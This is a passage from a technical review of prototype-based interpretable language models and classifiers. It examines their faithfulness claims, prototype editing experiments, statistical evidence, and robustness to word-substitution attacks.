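$$\Delta\boldsymbol{\ell} = \alpha\sum_{i \in S} \tilde{a}_i\,W\mathbf{p}_i, \qquad \alpha = -5$$

to the logits, where $S$ is the set of flagged prototypes and $\tilde{a}_i$ is a prototype's similarity before the top-$k$ selection. A factor of −1 would just cancel the contribution of an active prototype. With −5, the model steers away from these prototypes, even from those that were not active. The experiment therefore tests a stronger intervention than removing their influence.

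A language model rated 50,000 pairs of texts, one with suppression and one without, for sexual content on a scale from 0 to 2. Suppression lowered the average rating from 0.67 to 0.15. All 555 texts that scored 2 without suppression scored lower with it, and 475 of them scored 0. However, of the 17,170 pairs in which the text without suppression scored 0, 2,060 had a higher score with suppression. Average writing quality stayed at about 1 out of 2, meaning understandable but awkward text, so there was little quality to lose. Quality dropped sharply with a factor of −20.

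The keyword search also flags prototypes for ordinary language about gender. One of the two printed examples favours "woman", "girl", "female" and "transgender" along with sexual terms, so suppressing it could affect texts about women's health or history. The researchers acknowledge such false positives but did not measure how suppressing them affects ordinary text.

### Prototypes in place of self-attention

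*Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "prototype" in a different sense, for a trained vector belonging to a channel that passes information between tokens. In an ordinary transformer, self-attention lets each token draw information from every earlier token, so computation grows with the square of the text's length. The paper's model, ProtoT, instead passes the information through 32 channels per layer, each with its own prototype.

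Each token first distributes its information over the channels. Token $j$ gives channel $k$ the share $w_{jk}$, which comes from a softmax over the token's similarities to the 32 prototypes. The channel keeps a running average in which older tokens count less:

$$\mathbf{m}_k = \frac{\sum_{j<i}\beta_k^{\,i-j}\,w_{jk}\,V\mathbf{x}_j}{\sum_{j<i}\beta_k^{\,i-j}\,w_{jk}}, \qquad \mathbf{y}_i = U\sum_{k} r_{ik}\,\mathbf{m}_k$$

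Here $\mathbf{x}_j$ is the vector of an earlier token, $U$ and $V$ are learned matrices, and $\beta_k$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. With $\beta_k = 0.5$, a token's influence halves at every step, and with 0.99 it takes about 69 steps to halve. The current token $i$ reads from the channels with shares $r_{ik}$, which depend on its similarity to the prototypes. Training tends to make each channel specialise, because putting dates and illnesses in the same channel, for example, would blur their information into one average.

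These prototypes are not reference cases, since no term in the model's training objective ties them to examples. They also don't represent classes or next tokens. To find out what a channel does, the researchers looked at the texts that write to it most strongly. They found channels for names, verbs, dates, illnesses and school stories.

GPT-5.1 rated such collections of texts from 1 to 10 for how clearly their main theme was separated from other themes. The prototypes averaged 6.5, compared with 5.9 for the best set of sparse-autoencoder features from a comparable LLaMA-style transformer and 5.0 for that transformer's attention heads. GPT-5.1 also counted an average of 3.9 unrelated themes among a prototype's ten texts, so many channels still mix several themes. Yordanov and colleagues warn against treating the labels as ground truth.

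The next table compares ProtoT with a LLaMA-style transformer and with Mamba and DeltaNet, two other designs whose computation grows linearly with text length. All four were trained on the same collection of about 250 million tokens. GLUE is the set of language tasks also used to test proto-lm. The Elo rating summarises pairwise comparisons in which a language model judged the quality of the generated texts.

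| Model | Perplexity | GLUE average | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-style transformer | 25.8 | 71.6 | 975 |
| Mamba | 26.5 | 68.6 | 1,042 |
| ProtoT | 29.5 | 67.6 | 1,021 |
| DeltaNet | 31.5 | 64.5 | 962 |

ProtoT ranks between Mamba and DeltaNet on all three measures. Although ProtoT has higher perplexity than the LLaMA-style model, it leads that model by 46 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 57% of comparisons. In smaller experiments, ProtoT's perplexity rose from 80.7 to 83.0 when the context grew from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, while the other three models improved. The channels apparently cannot hold that much information at this size. ProtoT generates text faster than the LLaMA-style model only at about 32,000 tokens or more, far beyond the lengths at which the researchers measured its perplexity.

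To test whether they could edit the model through its prototypes, Yordanov and colleagues shut off single channels. Channel 7 in layer 9 responds to words such as "women" and "girls". In the sentence that had activated this channel most strongly in their data, stopping it from receiving information lowered the probability of "women" from 3.2% to about 2.7%, a relative drop of 16.6%. In the other four contexts with "women", the changes ranged from −2.3% to +3.5%, and the probability rose in two of them.

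The largest relative drops for "COVID" and "New Zealand" were about 22%, and the average drops were 4.5% and 10%, respectively. Perplexity rarely changed by more than 4%. The edits therefore did little damage elsewhere, but most also had little effect on their target. The model may store the same concept in several layers, in which case shutting off one channel would leave the others intact.

### Imitating a language model's classifications

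PRISM and ProtoT require a new language model, whereas ProtoSurE, the sentence-prototype classifier from *Learning to Explain*, is meant to explain an existing one. The researchers asked a language model to classify about 2,000 texts per dataset and trained ProtoSurE to reproduce its labels. They also estimated which words had influenced the language model most and gave these words more attention in the classifier.

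ProtoSurE's agreement with the language models averaged 89.6%. It was lowest for Llama-3.2-3B on encyclopaedia entries (70.2%) and highest for Mistral-7B on hotel reviews (98.7%). With only 128 training texts, agreement was between 80% and 85% in most cases.

To test faithfulness, the researchers ranked the sentences of each text by importance, removed or added them in that order, and recorded how the prediction changed. They compared ProtoSurE with four standard methods for estimating word importance: SHAP, integrated gradients, occlusion and DeepLIFT. The table shows averages over four language models and four datasets.

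| Measure | Better if | ProtoSurE | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness: loss of confidence without the top sentences | Higher | 0.235 | 0.164 |
| Sufficiency: loss of confidence with only the top sentences | Lower | 0.131 | 0.141 |
| Share of sentences to remove before the label changes | Lower | 0.685 | 0.706 |
| Share of labels that change without the top sentence | Higher | 0.187 | 0.158 |
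| Correlation of importance with the effect of removing each sentence | Higher | 0.105 | 0.095 |
| Correlation of importance with the effect of adding sentences | Higher | 0.336 | 0.334 |

ProtoSurE has the best average on all six measures and the best average rank, 1.55. Integrated gradients comes second with 2.46, followed by occlusion with 3.01, SHAP with 3.60 and DeepLIFT with 4.39. The printed formulas for comprehensiveness and sufficiency subtract the average loss from 1, which would reverse the measures' meaning, but the reported values fit the usual definitions.

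ProtoSurE's leads are small except on comprehensiveness. The comparison also put the other methods at a disadvantage, because they score words and the researchers averaged those scores over each sentence. Even ProtoSurE's importance scores barely predict which sentence matters most when removed, with a correlation of 0.105.

High agreement also cannot show how the language model reached its labels, because different rules can produce the same labels. Suppose the language model calls a hotel review positive when the guest recommends the hotel, while ProtoSurE does so when the guest praises the staff. If praise and recommendations nearly always occur together, the two models will agree on almost every review, but ProtoSurE's explanations will be wrong. The models would disagree only on unusual reviews, such as one that praises the staff but advises against staying.

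The experiments show that the labels do little to determine the explanation. For the hotel reviews that Llama-3.1-8B labelled, ProtoSurE reached 96.7% agreement with 10 prototypes, 98.0% with 40 and 98.2% with 100. Each version would explain the same labels with a different set of prototypes, and their agreement rates give almost no reason to prefer one. Leaving out information about influential words lowered agreement by less than one percentage point. ProtoSurE also ignores the order of sentences, so it could not show that a language model had relied on a reviewer's change of mind. According to the paper, the explanations are only as faithful as ProtoSurE's approximation of the language model. However, even perfect agreement on the labels would not establish the language model's reasons for choosing them.

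## Editing prototypes to change a model's behaviour

Users can delete a bad prototype from a prototype classifier or replace it with a better one, which they cannot do with an ordinary neural network. Most editing methods then retrain at least part of the model, and the effect of the edit depends largely on this retraining.

### Tying a prototype to its text

ProSeNet's users can create, revise or delete a prototype. A user might replace a long, rambling review with "service is slow", for instance. The model then trains further on the original data, but Ming, Qu and their co-authors change the procedure in two ways. Gradient descent no longer moves the prototype vectors freely. Instead, each prototype stays tied to its text $s_i$ through the encoder $r$:

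$$\mathbf{p}_i = r(s_i)$$

They also switch projection off, because it could replace the user's text with a different training review.

After retraining, the prototype still displays the text the user chose, and the model computes with that text's own embedding. With display-only matching, the prototype's embedding can differ from that of the text shown. But the encoder changes during retraining, so different texts may end up close to the prototype. The table uses invented distances to show how this could affect the prototype "service is slow".

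| New review | Squared distance before | Similarity before | Squared distance after | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The waiter took forever" | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.3 | 0.74 |
| "The soup was cold" | 3.0 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.67 |

The user wanted a prototype for slow service, but after retraining it matches complaints of any kind. The training objective does not discourage this, because a review about slow service and a review with another complaint are both negative, and moving their representations closer together can make the label easier to predict. The text displayed for the prototype does not show the change.

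Retraining can also make an edit ineffective by changing the linear layer's weights. ProSeNet applies an L1 penalty to these weights, so a new prototype that adds little to accuracy may end up with almost no weight. It would still appear in the list of prototypes but hardly affect any prediction.

### The crowd study in two rounds

Ming and colleagues ran a crowd study to test whether editing prototypes brings the similarities a model computes closer to people's judgements. In each of 70 questions, respondents chose the best match from three candidate prototypes, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the model's. After the first round, they revised 13 prototypes, removed 5 and retrained the model. Agreement with the majority rose from 61.8% to 68.2% in the second round. Choosing at random would produce agreement about a third of the time.

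With 70 questions in each round, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.618 \times 0.382}{70} + \frac{0.682 \times 0.318}{70}} \approx 0.080$$

The rise of 6.4 percentage points is smaller than its standard error of 8.0 points, and the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 22. Each round would have needed about 425 questions for a rise of this size to be just statistically significant.

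This calculation assumes different questions in the two rounds. Reusing the questions would remove some of the noise, but chance could still explain the rise. A rise of 6.4 points on 70 questions is a net gain of four or five questions. At best, the model switched to the majority's answer on five questions and away from it on none. If the edits made no difference and each switch were equally likely to go either way, the probability that all five would go the same way would be $2 \times (1/2)^5$, or about 6%. Reusing the questions would also favour the edited model, because the researchers could have revised the prototypes that had done badly on them. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of questions out of 70, so the researchers may have left some questions out, which would slightly increase the uncertainty.

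The researchers made the edits themselves, so the study does not show whether domain experts or other users could improve a model this way. They also dropped respondents with less than 50% agreement. This removes people who clicked at random, but may remove people who consistently read the reviews differently.

Even a clear rise would not prove that the edits caused it, because the model also received extra training. Separating the two effects would require a control model trained for just as long without the edits.

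### Strong, weak and soft feedback in iProto-Trex

Friedrich and colleagues added prototype editing to Proto-Trex and called the result iProto-Trex. The encoder stays frozen, so editing a prototype and retraining the model does not change how similar any two texts' embeddings are.

Users who know what they want can remove, add or replace a prototype. These edits need no special loss term, because the user sets the prototypes directly and only the linear layer is retrained. Friedrich and colleagues call this strong-knowledge interaction.

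Users who only know that they dislike a prototype can freeze the ones they like and have the model relearn the others, either from new starting points (re-initialisation) or from their current positions (fine-tuning). Users can also shorten the displayed text.

A third option, soft feedback, lets the user suggest a text and state a certainty $c$ between 0 and 1. According to the description, the model should move the old prototype towards the suggestion, more closely the more certain the user is. A loss term that does this is

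$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{interact}} = -\lambda_6 \min\big(\mathrm{sim}(\mathbf{p}_{old}, \mathbf{p}_{new}),\, c\big)$$

The loss rewards similarity to the suggestion only up to $c$, but the printed formula has a maximum in place of the minimum and no minus sign. Minimising the printed formula would push the prototype away from the suggestion whenever their similarity exceeded $c$, and would have no effect at $c = 1$.

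The researchers tried the methods on one influential prototype for negative Yelp reviews. The suggested text was "They offer a bad service." The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent.

| Edit | Accuracy | Displayed text afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.64 | Horrible service, no care for safety or customers |
| None, but linear layer retrained | 93.64 | Same review |
| Shorten | 93.64 | Same review, cut short |
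| Remove | 93.61 | None |
| Add | 93.79 | The suggested text, alongside the old review |
| Replace | 93.78 | The suggested text |
| Re-initialise | 93.80 | Terrible delivery, mean staff, small portions |
| Fine-tune | 93.81 | Same delivery review |
| Soft feedback, $c = 0.5$ | 93.81 | Same delivery review |
| Soft feedback, $c = 0.9$ | 93.79 | Bad food, bad service, cheesy entertainment |
| Soft feedback, $c = 1$ | 93.79 | The suggested text |

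At a certainty of 0.5, fine-tuning produced the same review as it did without the suggestion, because two clearly negative prototypes already have a similarity above 0.5. At 0.9, the user got a review that mentions bad service but also complains about food and entertainment. The user got the suggested text only at full certainty, so in this example soft feedback offered little between ignoring the suggestion and adopting it in full.

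The largest gain, 0.17 points, is about 50 reviews in a test set of at most 30,000. Accuracy varied about as much between runs of the unedited model, whose five-run average has a published margin of ±0.16. Across two encoders and three datasets, the edited models scored between 0.07 points lower and 0.37 points higher than the unedited ones, mostly within the margins. The edits did not measurably reduce accuracy, but there is little support for the claim that users can improve it.

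Friedrich and colleagues included a control with a retrained linear layer and no edit, which shows that the small gains did not come from retraining alone. But they report no recruited users and evidently played the role of the user themselves, so statements about preferences and trust remain untested.

A second example shows how an edit affects an explanation. The input describes staff as available to help but limited by "the knowledge and understanding of the individual", and the model labels it negative. Each cell is the similarity multiplied by the weight.

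| Displayed review | Before interaction | After interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Staff treat customers as a bother | 0.58 × 6.95 = 4.01 | not in the top three |
| "They offer a bad service." | not present | 0.50 × 3.25 = 1.63 |
| Seated late, long wait for food | 0.38 × 2.61 = 1.00 | 0.38 × 4.17 = 1.58 |
| Rude and incompetent staff | 0.36 × 2.02 = 0.73 | 0.36 × 3.01 = 1.08 |

The similarities of the last two reviews stay the same because the encoder is frozen, but their weights rise by about half. The top review supplied 70% of the total from the three displayed prototypes before the interaction, but only 38% afterwards, hardly more than the complaint about waiting. A user who asked for a shorter, clearer reason therefore also got one that is spread more evenly across the prototypes.

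The new explanation may also be less informative. "They offer a bad service" would fit thousands of reviews, while the earlier text describes how the staff behaved. The user also made up the new sentence, so it no longer refers to an earlier case that readers can look up.

### ProtoSteer, an editor for domain experts

*ProtoSteer* (2019) turns ProSeNet's editing scheme into a visual tool for experts who cannot program a model. *A Survey of Visual Analytics Techniques for Machine Learning* (2020) describes four coordinated views in which users inspect prototypes and add, delete or revise them before the model is retrained.

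The overview shows each prototype with its class weights, the sequences for which it is the nearest prototype, and how many of these sequences the model classifies correctly. An expert can sort the list to bring near-duplicates together or to find prototypes whose neighbours the model often misclassifies. Another view plots how the encoder's internal state changes from event to event.

To create a prototype, the expert can search the stored data for suitable sequences. An exact search scores each sequence by how much of the query it contains in the right order:

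$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{length of the longest common subsequence}}{\text{length of the query}}$$

For the query "service slow", the review "service was slow" scores 1 because both words occur in order, even though another word separates them. "Slow but friendly service" scores only 0.5. A softer search compares embeddings, so it can also find reviews that express the same meaning in other words. Prototypes chosen from stored sequences are always real cases, unlike the made-up sentence in the iProto-Trex example.

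After each edit and retraining, the tool can compare every prototype's neighbours with those it had before, which addresses the main weakness of ProSeNet's scheme. If the prototype "service is slow" now has complaints about cold soup among its neighbours, the expert can see them and undo the edit. The expert still has to notice the pattern among many reviews.

The developers ran case studies and expert interviews on sentiment analysis and vehicle fault logs. They concluded that experts' edits can make a model more interpretable, with concise prototypes and similar accuracy. The survey makes a stronger claim, that the tool retrains the model for better performance. Interviews can establish whether experts find the tool usable, but not whether an edited model uses different evidence.

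### Deleting a prototype but keeping the reason

Suppose sushi restaurants in the training data mostly get good reviews, and a model has learned to treat the mention of sushi as a sign of praise. Two of its prototypes are "the sushi was great" and "lovely fresh rolls", with weights of 2 and 1 for the positive class. A new review has a similarity of 0.6 to both, so together they contribute 1.8 to the positive score. If a user deletes the first prototype and retraining raises the second one's weight from 1 to 3, the second alone contributes 1.8 and the prediction is unchanged.

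The same can happen with many prototypes. Let $a_d$ be the similarity to the deleted prototype, and suppose that a weighted sum of the other similarities reproduces it:

$$a_d = \sum_{i \neq d} \beta_i\, a_i$$

Retraining can then restore every logit exactly by changing each weight $W_{ci}$ to $W_{ci} + \beta_i W_{cd}$. In practice the match is only approximate, but it gets closer as the number of prototypes grows. The iProto-Trex experiment is consistent with this compensation, since removing an influential prototype lowered performance by only 0.03 points. ProSeNet can also compensate through its encoder, which can move another prototype's text closer to the reviews that the deleted one used to match.

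Work on images provides more direct evidence. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) tried to remove 10 of the 21 prototypes from a skin-cancer classifier because they focused on the background or duplicated others. One of the ten could not be removed without reducing accuracy. The researchers therefore generated 25 more prototypes from the same network, but 9 of these also focused mainly on the background. After they removed all 19 unwanted prototypes, 27 were left and the model matched its original accuracy. Deleting the first ten would not have kept the background out of new prototypes, because the encoder still represented it.

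*Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) tries to prevent a model from relearning a shortcut. A user marks a prototype as misleading, and the method extracts and stores the image region that contains 95% of its activation. In further training, a forgetting loss penalises any prototype of that class that responds to the stored region, while a remembering loss protects the prototypes the user approved. For text, the stored region could be a span of words if the model compares spans rather than whole documents.

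Another approach changes the training data. For an image model, *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) pastes patches showing the unwanted concept into training images at random, which should make the concept a poor predictor of the class. The equivalent for the restaurant model would be to insert phrases about sushi into both positive and negative reviews, so that mentions of sushi no longer predict the label.

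Editing prototypes at prediction time avoids the problem of retraining, because there is no further training in which the model could relearn the old behaviour. *Prototype Language Models* suppressed prototypes for sexual content this way, and also boosted a group of science and technology prototypes to shift a text towards defensive cybersecurity. However, the hidden states still carry whatever the model learned from the data.

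### Testing whether the reason has changed

If the encoder is frozen or the prototype stays tied to its text, an edit can guarantee that the model compares inputs with the chosen reference case. The model may still use the evidence the user objected to, and checking this requires testing it on inputs that differ in that evidence and as little else as possible.

For the sushi example, one could write $n$ pairs of reviews that are identical except that one mentions sushi and the other mentions pasta. With $g$ as the positive logit minus the negative logit, the average effect of the word is

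$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[g(x_i^{\text{sushi}}) - g(x_i^{\text{pasta}})\big]$$

If $\Delta$ is 0.9 before the edit and 0.8 after retraining, the model still treats sushi as praise, and the edit has mainly changed the explanation. If $\Delta$ falls to 0.1, the model has largely stopped treating sushi as praise. Two comparison models would show whether the edit caused the change: one retrained without any edit, and one retrained after deleting a randomly chosen prototype. Testing other cuisines would also show whether the edit had damaged judgements that the user never questioned.

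Yordanov and colleagues used a similar approach on their language model. They reset a single prototype that seemed to encode women and girls, then measured how the predictions changed on sentences about that subject. They used the sentence that had led them to the prototype and six new ones written by another language model, which guards against an effect specific to the original sentence.

Accuracy on ordinary test data cannot replace such a test. If sushi is associated with good reviews in the data, a model that stops using the word should become slightly less accurate there. Unchanged accuracy, which Friedrich and colleagues and *ProtoSteer* present as a success, would also be expected if an edit had not changed the model's reasons. A better check would use reviews in which the association is reversed, with sushi mentioned mainly in complaints. A model that still relies on the word should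 do badly on these, whatever its prototypes look like.

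## Whether the explanation matches the computation

Das and colleagues call ProtoTEx "faithful by design" because of its linear layer, whose constant they set to zero "so that all information goes through the prototypes". Xie and colleagues similarly argue that proto-lm's explanations are faithful because a user can observe exactly how much each prototype contributes to the output.

Both arguments concern the last step of the calculation. Suppose a user reads that a model labelled a review negative because it resembles an earlier complaint. The user will also assume that the model actually compared the review with that complaint, and that the two are similar for the reason a reader would notice. Any one of these three claims can be false on its own.

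| Link | What the reader assumes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to class score | The displayed cases decided the label | Prototypes that are not displayed, or a constant, matter more |
| Displayed case to prototype vector | The model compared the input with this text | The vector lies far from the text |
| Input words to similarity | The texts are similar for the visible reason | The encoder responds to something else, such as length or topic |

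Only the step from similarities to class score is open to inspection by design, because anyone with the similarities and weights can repeat the sum. Projection makes the displayed case match the prototype vector exactly, and without it a developer can at least measure the gap between them. But computing the similarities from the words involves every layer of the encoder. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying language model limits how interpretable proto-lm can be.

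In ProtoTEx, even the sum is harder to interpret than the linear layer suggests, because each normalised distance depends on the distances to all prototypes. If the distances to three prototypes are 4, 6 and 8, the distance of 6 normalises to 0 and that prototype contributes nothing. Without the farthest prototype, the same distance would normalise to 1 and the prototype would contribute its full weight. The list of contributions therefore does not show what the score would have been without a given prototype.

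Xie and colleagues also make a theoretical argument. They treat inverse distances as probabilities, so a training example twice as close to a prototype is twice as probable. They extend this reasoning to predictions, but a prediction depends on the sum of weighted similarities to all prototypes. Suppose one positive prototype lies at distance 1 from a review and five negative prototypes lie at distance 2, each with a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the other. With inverse distance as the similarity, the positive class scores 1 and the negative class 2.5, so the model classifies the review as negative even though its nearest prototype is positive.

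### Removing and keeping prototypes in proto-lm

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency were originally measures for highlighted words. If $r$ is the highlighted part of a text $x$ and $p$ is the probability of the predicted class, they are

$$\text{Comp} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{Suff} = p(x) - p(r)$$

A good highlight has high comprehensiveness, because the model loses confidence without those words, and low sufficiency, because it needs little else.

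Xie and colleagues apply the measures to prototypes. They select the $k$% of prototypes most similar to the input and set either their weights or all the other weights to zero. With $z(P)$ as the predicted class's logit when all prototypes $P$ are present, and $S$ as the selected ones, the measures become

$$\text{Comp} = \frac{z(P) - z(P \setminus S)}{z(P)}, \qquad \text{Suff} = \frac{z(P) - z(S)}{z(P)}$$

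Xie and colleagues removed or kept 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the prototypes and averaged the results over SST-2, QNLI, MNLI and SST-5, which has five grades of sentiment. Comprehensiveness generally rose as they removed more of the most similar prototypes, and sufficiency generally fell as they kept more of them. The score changed little when they removed the least similar prototypes, but a lot when they kept only those. They take these trends as evidence that the prototypes influence the decision and explain it faithfully.

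Simple arithmetic produces the same trends. The table shows an invented model with four prototypes and no constant term, whose logit for the predicted class is 4.0.

| Prototype | Similarity | Weight | Contribution | Comp if removed | Suff if kept alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 3 | 2.4 | 60% | 40% |
| B | 0.40 | 2 | 0.8 | 20% | 80% |
| C | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| D | 0.10 | 3 | 0.3 | 7.5% | 92.5% |

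Setting a prototype's weight to zero removes exactly its contribution, so the score must change unless that contribution was already zero. Every number in the table would stay the same if the display showed unrelated text for prototype A, or if the encoder only counted exclamation marks but produced the same four similarities. The test therefore cannot detect a failure in either of the other two links.

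The two measures also do not provide independent evidence. Let $C_S$ be the total contribution of the selected prototypes, $C_R$ the total for the rest, and $b$ a constant, so that $z = b + C_S + C_R$. Then

$$\text{Comp} = \frac{C_S}{z}, \qquad \text{Suff} = \frac{C_R}{z}, \qquad \text{Comp} + \text{Suff} = 1 - \frac{b}{z}$$

The published formula for proto-lm has no constant, so the two values add up to 1 and each determines the other.

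Xie and colleagues chose which prototypes to remove by similarity rather than by contribution. If the most similar prototypes had small weights, removing them would have barely lowered the score, and if they had negative weights, which proto-lm allows, removing them would have raised it. The results suggest instead that similarity is a reasonable guide to contribution in proto-lm. This matters because the display shows the most similar prototypes, but the finding is only about the linear layer.

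The paper also leaves unclear what the percentages measure, because it calls the quantity both the model's confidence and a logit. If the other class in the invented example has a logit of 0, removing A lowers the logit by 60% but the probability by only 15%, from 0.98 to 0.83. This makes the results hard to compare with tests that use probabilities.

### Proto-Trex and film reviews

Friedrich and colleagues tested Proto-Trex on film reviews in which people had marked the passages that justify the label. They measured how much the predicted class's probability changed when they deleted these passages or kept only them. In a separate test, they removed the most important prototype for each review and measured accuracy again. Their results include versions with interactively edited prototypes.

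| Model | Comp | Suff | Accuracy | Accuracy without the top prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.22 | −0.08 | 80.1% | 69.7% |
| SBERT, edited | 0.21 | −0.08 | 80.2% | 70.8% |
| GPT-2 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 84.6% | 49.9% |
| GPT-2, edited | 0.13 | 0.02 | 84.8% | 55.7% |

The SBERT model's confidence falls by 22 percentage points on average when the passages marked by annotators are removed, and rises by 8 points when only those passages are kept. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that their models are generally faithful because people's reasons agree with the model's. But the annotators marked the passages without reference to any model's reasoning, and the test does not use the displayed prototypes. One could calculate the same two figures for SBERT with an ordinary output layer, but the published comparison does not include that baseline.

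*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) describes a thought experiment in which an explanation stays the same but the system behind it is replaced with one that decides differently. The explanation is as convincing as before, but it no longer reflects how the system works. Human annotations also stay the same whichever model a researcher tests, so agreement with them shows that a model uses evidence people find reasonable, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

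Removing the top prototype tests part of the explanation. The GPT-2 model's accuracy falls to 49.9%, no better than guessing between two classes. However, the test lowers only the score of the class the model favoured. For example, if five positive prototypes contribute 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1 to a review's positive score, and five negative prototypes contribute 1.2 each to its negative score, the positive class wins 7 to 6. Without its strongest prototype, it loses 4 to 6. Removing a randomly chosen prototype as a control would show how much of the drop depends on choosing the top one.

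The drop also doesn't mean that only this prototype can supply the information the model needs. In the Yelp editing experiment, retraining the linear layer almost fully made up for a deleted prototype.

SBERT looks more faithful when judged by the human annotations, but GPT-2 looks more faithful when judged by removing a prototype, which causes a larger drop in GPT-2. The removal test cannot detect a weak link between a displayed review and the vector used in the computation. That link is weaker in the GPT-2 model, which uses display-only matching, than in the SBERT model, which computes with the embeddings of its displayed reviews.

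### Five displayed cases out of 1,000

Proto-lm's accuracy levels off at about 1,000 prototypes, but its questionnaires show only five. Five is 0.5% of 1,000, half the smallest percentage in the removal tests. Their share of the score depends on how fast similarity falls with distance. The next table is for a hypothetical class with 500 prototypes of equal weight, five at distance 1 from the input and 495 farther away.

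| Distance of the other 495 | Share of the five with inverse distance | Share of the five with ProSeNet's exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 17% |
| 3 | 3% | 97% |
| 10 | 9% | almost 100% |

Proto-lm uses inverse distance, so distant prototypes still add to the score. If all prototypes had equal weights, the five displayed ones would have to be 99 times closer than the others to supply half the score. The actual weights differ, and the published results do not show what share the displayed prototypes supply. But proto-lm's loss does not penalize many small contributions, and its cohesion term pulls the farthest prototypes of a class towards each text, which tends to even out the distances.

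A fairer measure would use the gap between the two highest class scores, because the softmax cancels anything that raises all scores equally. For displayed prototypes $D$, predicted class $c$ and runner-up $c'$, their share of the gap is

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in D}(W_{ci} - W_{c'i})\,a_i}{z_c - z_{c'}}$$

In the first row of the table, the predicted class scores 252.5 if all weights are 1. Another class with 500 prototypes, all at distance 2.5, would score 200. If each prototype has weight 0 for the opposite class, the five displayed prototypes account for 5 of the 52.5 points separating the two classes, or about 10%. This is more than their 2% share of the predicted class's score, but it still leaves most of the decision unexplained.

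A short list can cover much more when there are fewer prototypes. Proto-Trex has ten, and in the example of the customer who likes the food and service, the four displayed reviews contribute 8.77 in total. They are listed in order of importance and the last contributes 0.92, so the other six prototypes can add at most 5.52. The four reviews therefore account for at least 61% of the positive contributions.

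A constant in the linear layer adds to the score, but no displayed case explains that addition. In the invented model with a logit of 4, a constant of 1 would raise the logit to 5 and make up 20% of it. Neither ProtoTEx nor Proto-Trex has such a constant. Das and colleagues report that it made no difference in early experiments with normalised distances. The residual in *Prototype Language Models* also adds to the score without a reference case, but unlike the constant, it changes with the input.

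Removing the constant does not always remove its effect. In the example with 495 prototypes at distance 2, those prototypes add 247.5 to the score. If most texts are about equally far from them, they add nearly the same amount to most texts' scores, as a constant would. Each part of that amount belongs to a prototype, but a reader would learn little about the text from a list of those parts.

### Altered words and misspellings

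The tests so far reveal little about how the encoder computes a similarity from words. A more direct approach is to change words in the input and measure the effect on the similarities. Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2023) changed words on a large scale in *Robust Text Classification*, but mainly to test whether prototypes make predictions harder to manipulate.

The researchers compared ordinary classifiers with prototype versions that used the same encoders: BERT, ELECTRA and the encoder part of BART. In both kinds of model, they trained only the last encoder layer, because the prototype models failed to converge when all layers were trained. The texts were film reviews (two classes), news articles (four) and encyclopaedia entries (nine). Five attack programs misspelled or replaced words to turn correct predictions into wrong ones.

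The table shows the success rate, in per cent, of TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms. Each cell gives the rate against the ordinary classifier first and the prototype model second.

| Encoder | News | Encyclopaedia entries | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 76.5 → 62.2 | 71.9 → 45.5 | 100.0 → 73.1 |
| BERT | 88.8 → 70.5 | 61.3 → 41.0 | 99.9 → 79.8 |
| ELECTRA | 87.9 → 70.2 | 75.3 → 35.6 | 99.3 → 78.0 |

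Prototype models had lower attack success rates in all 45 combinations of encoder, dataset and attack. But for this comparison, Sourati and colleagues chose the prototype settings that gave the greatest robustness. They chose from 270 combinations of two distance functions, five numbers of prototypes and three values for each of three loss weights, and the best of so many results will look good partly by chance.

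The choice of settings made a large difference when all models received the same altered texts, which had already fooled three other classifiers. With the best settings, prototype models were more accurate than ordinary classifiers in about 94% of comparisons, but when the researchers averaged over all settings, the figure was 31%. Ordinary classifiers that had also trained on altered texts beat the prototype models in 71% of comparisons. Sourati and colleagues note that prototypes don't need this extra training data.

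Another test used altered film-review sentences from AdvGLUE, a collection that people had checked. Prototypes raised accuracy with the three encoders from 29.8% to 50.4%, from 42.0% to 51.1%, and from 44.3% to 65.6%. Two of the three prototype models therefore did about as well as guessing between the two classes.

Sourati and colleagues attribute the robustness to geometry. Ordinary classifiers separate classes by planes, they argue, while prototype models compare an input with central examples. This does not fit the version with cosine similarity. If $v_j$ is the difference between the two class weights of prototype $j$, the gap between the logits, apart from a constant, is

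$$\sum_j v_j \frac{\mathbf{e}^\top \mathbf{p}_j}{\|\mathbf{e}\|\,\|\mathbf{p}_j\|} = \frac{\mathbf{e}^\top}{\|\mathbf{e}\|} \sum_j v_j \frac{\mathbf{p}_j}{\|\mathbf{p}_j\|}$$

This is a linear function of the embedding scaled to length 1, so the boundary is again a plane in that space. Yet the researchers found that the choice of distance function did not noticeably affect robustness. The gain may come from something else, such as the scaling or the additional loss terms.

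Attacks succeeded more often when one of those terms, the clustering loss, had a high weight, and also when the model had only two prototypes. Developers who strengthen the clustering to make prototypes easier to interpret may therefore make the model more vulnerable to attack.

In another test, GPT-3.5 paraphrased the texts. Both kinds of model were robust to the paraphrases, so the test did not distinguish between them. It also did not show whether the paraphrases activated the same prototypes as the originals, which would matter more for the explanations.

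Sourati and colleagues print three altered encyclopaedia entries with the two most important prototypes before and after the change. The category "Agent" includes people.

| Change | Prototypes before | Prototypes after | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diocese becomes a bishop | Place, place | The same two | Place, unchanged |
| A professor becomes a poet and scholar | Agent, agent | Agent, creative work | Agent, unchanged |
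| A saint becomes a street | Agent, agent | Place, place | Changes from agent to place |

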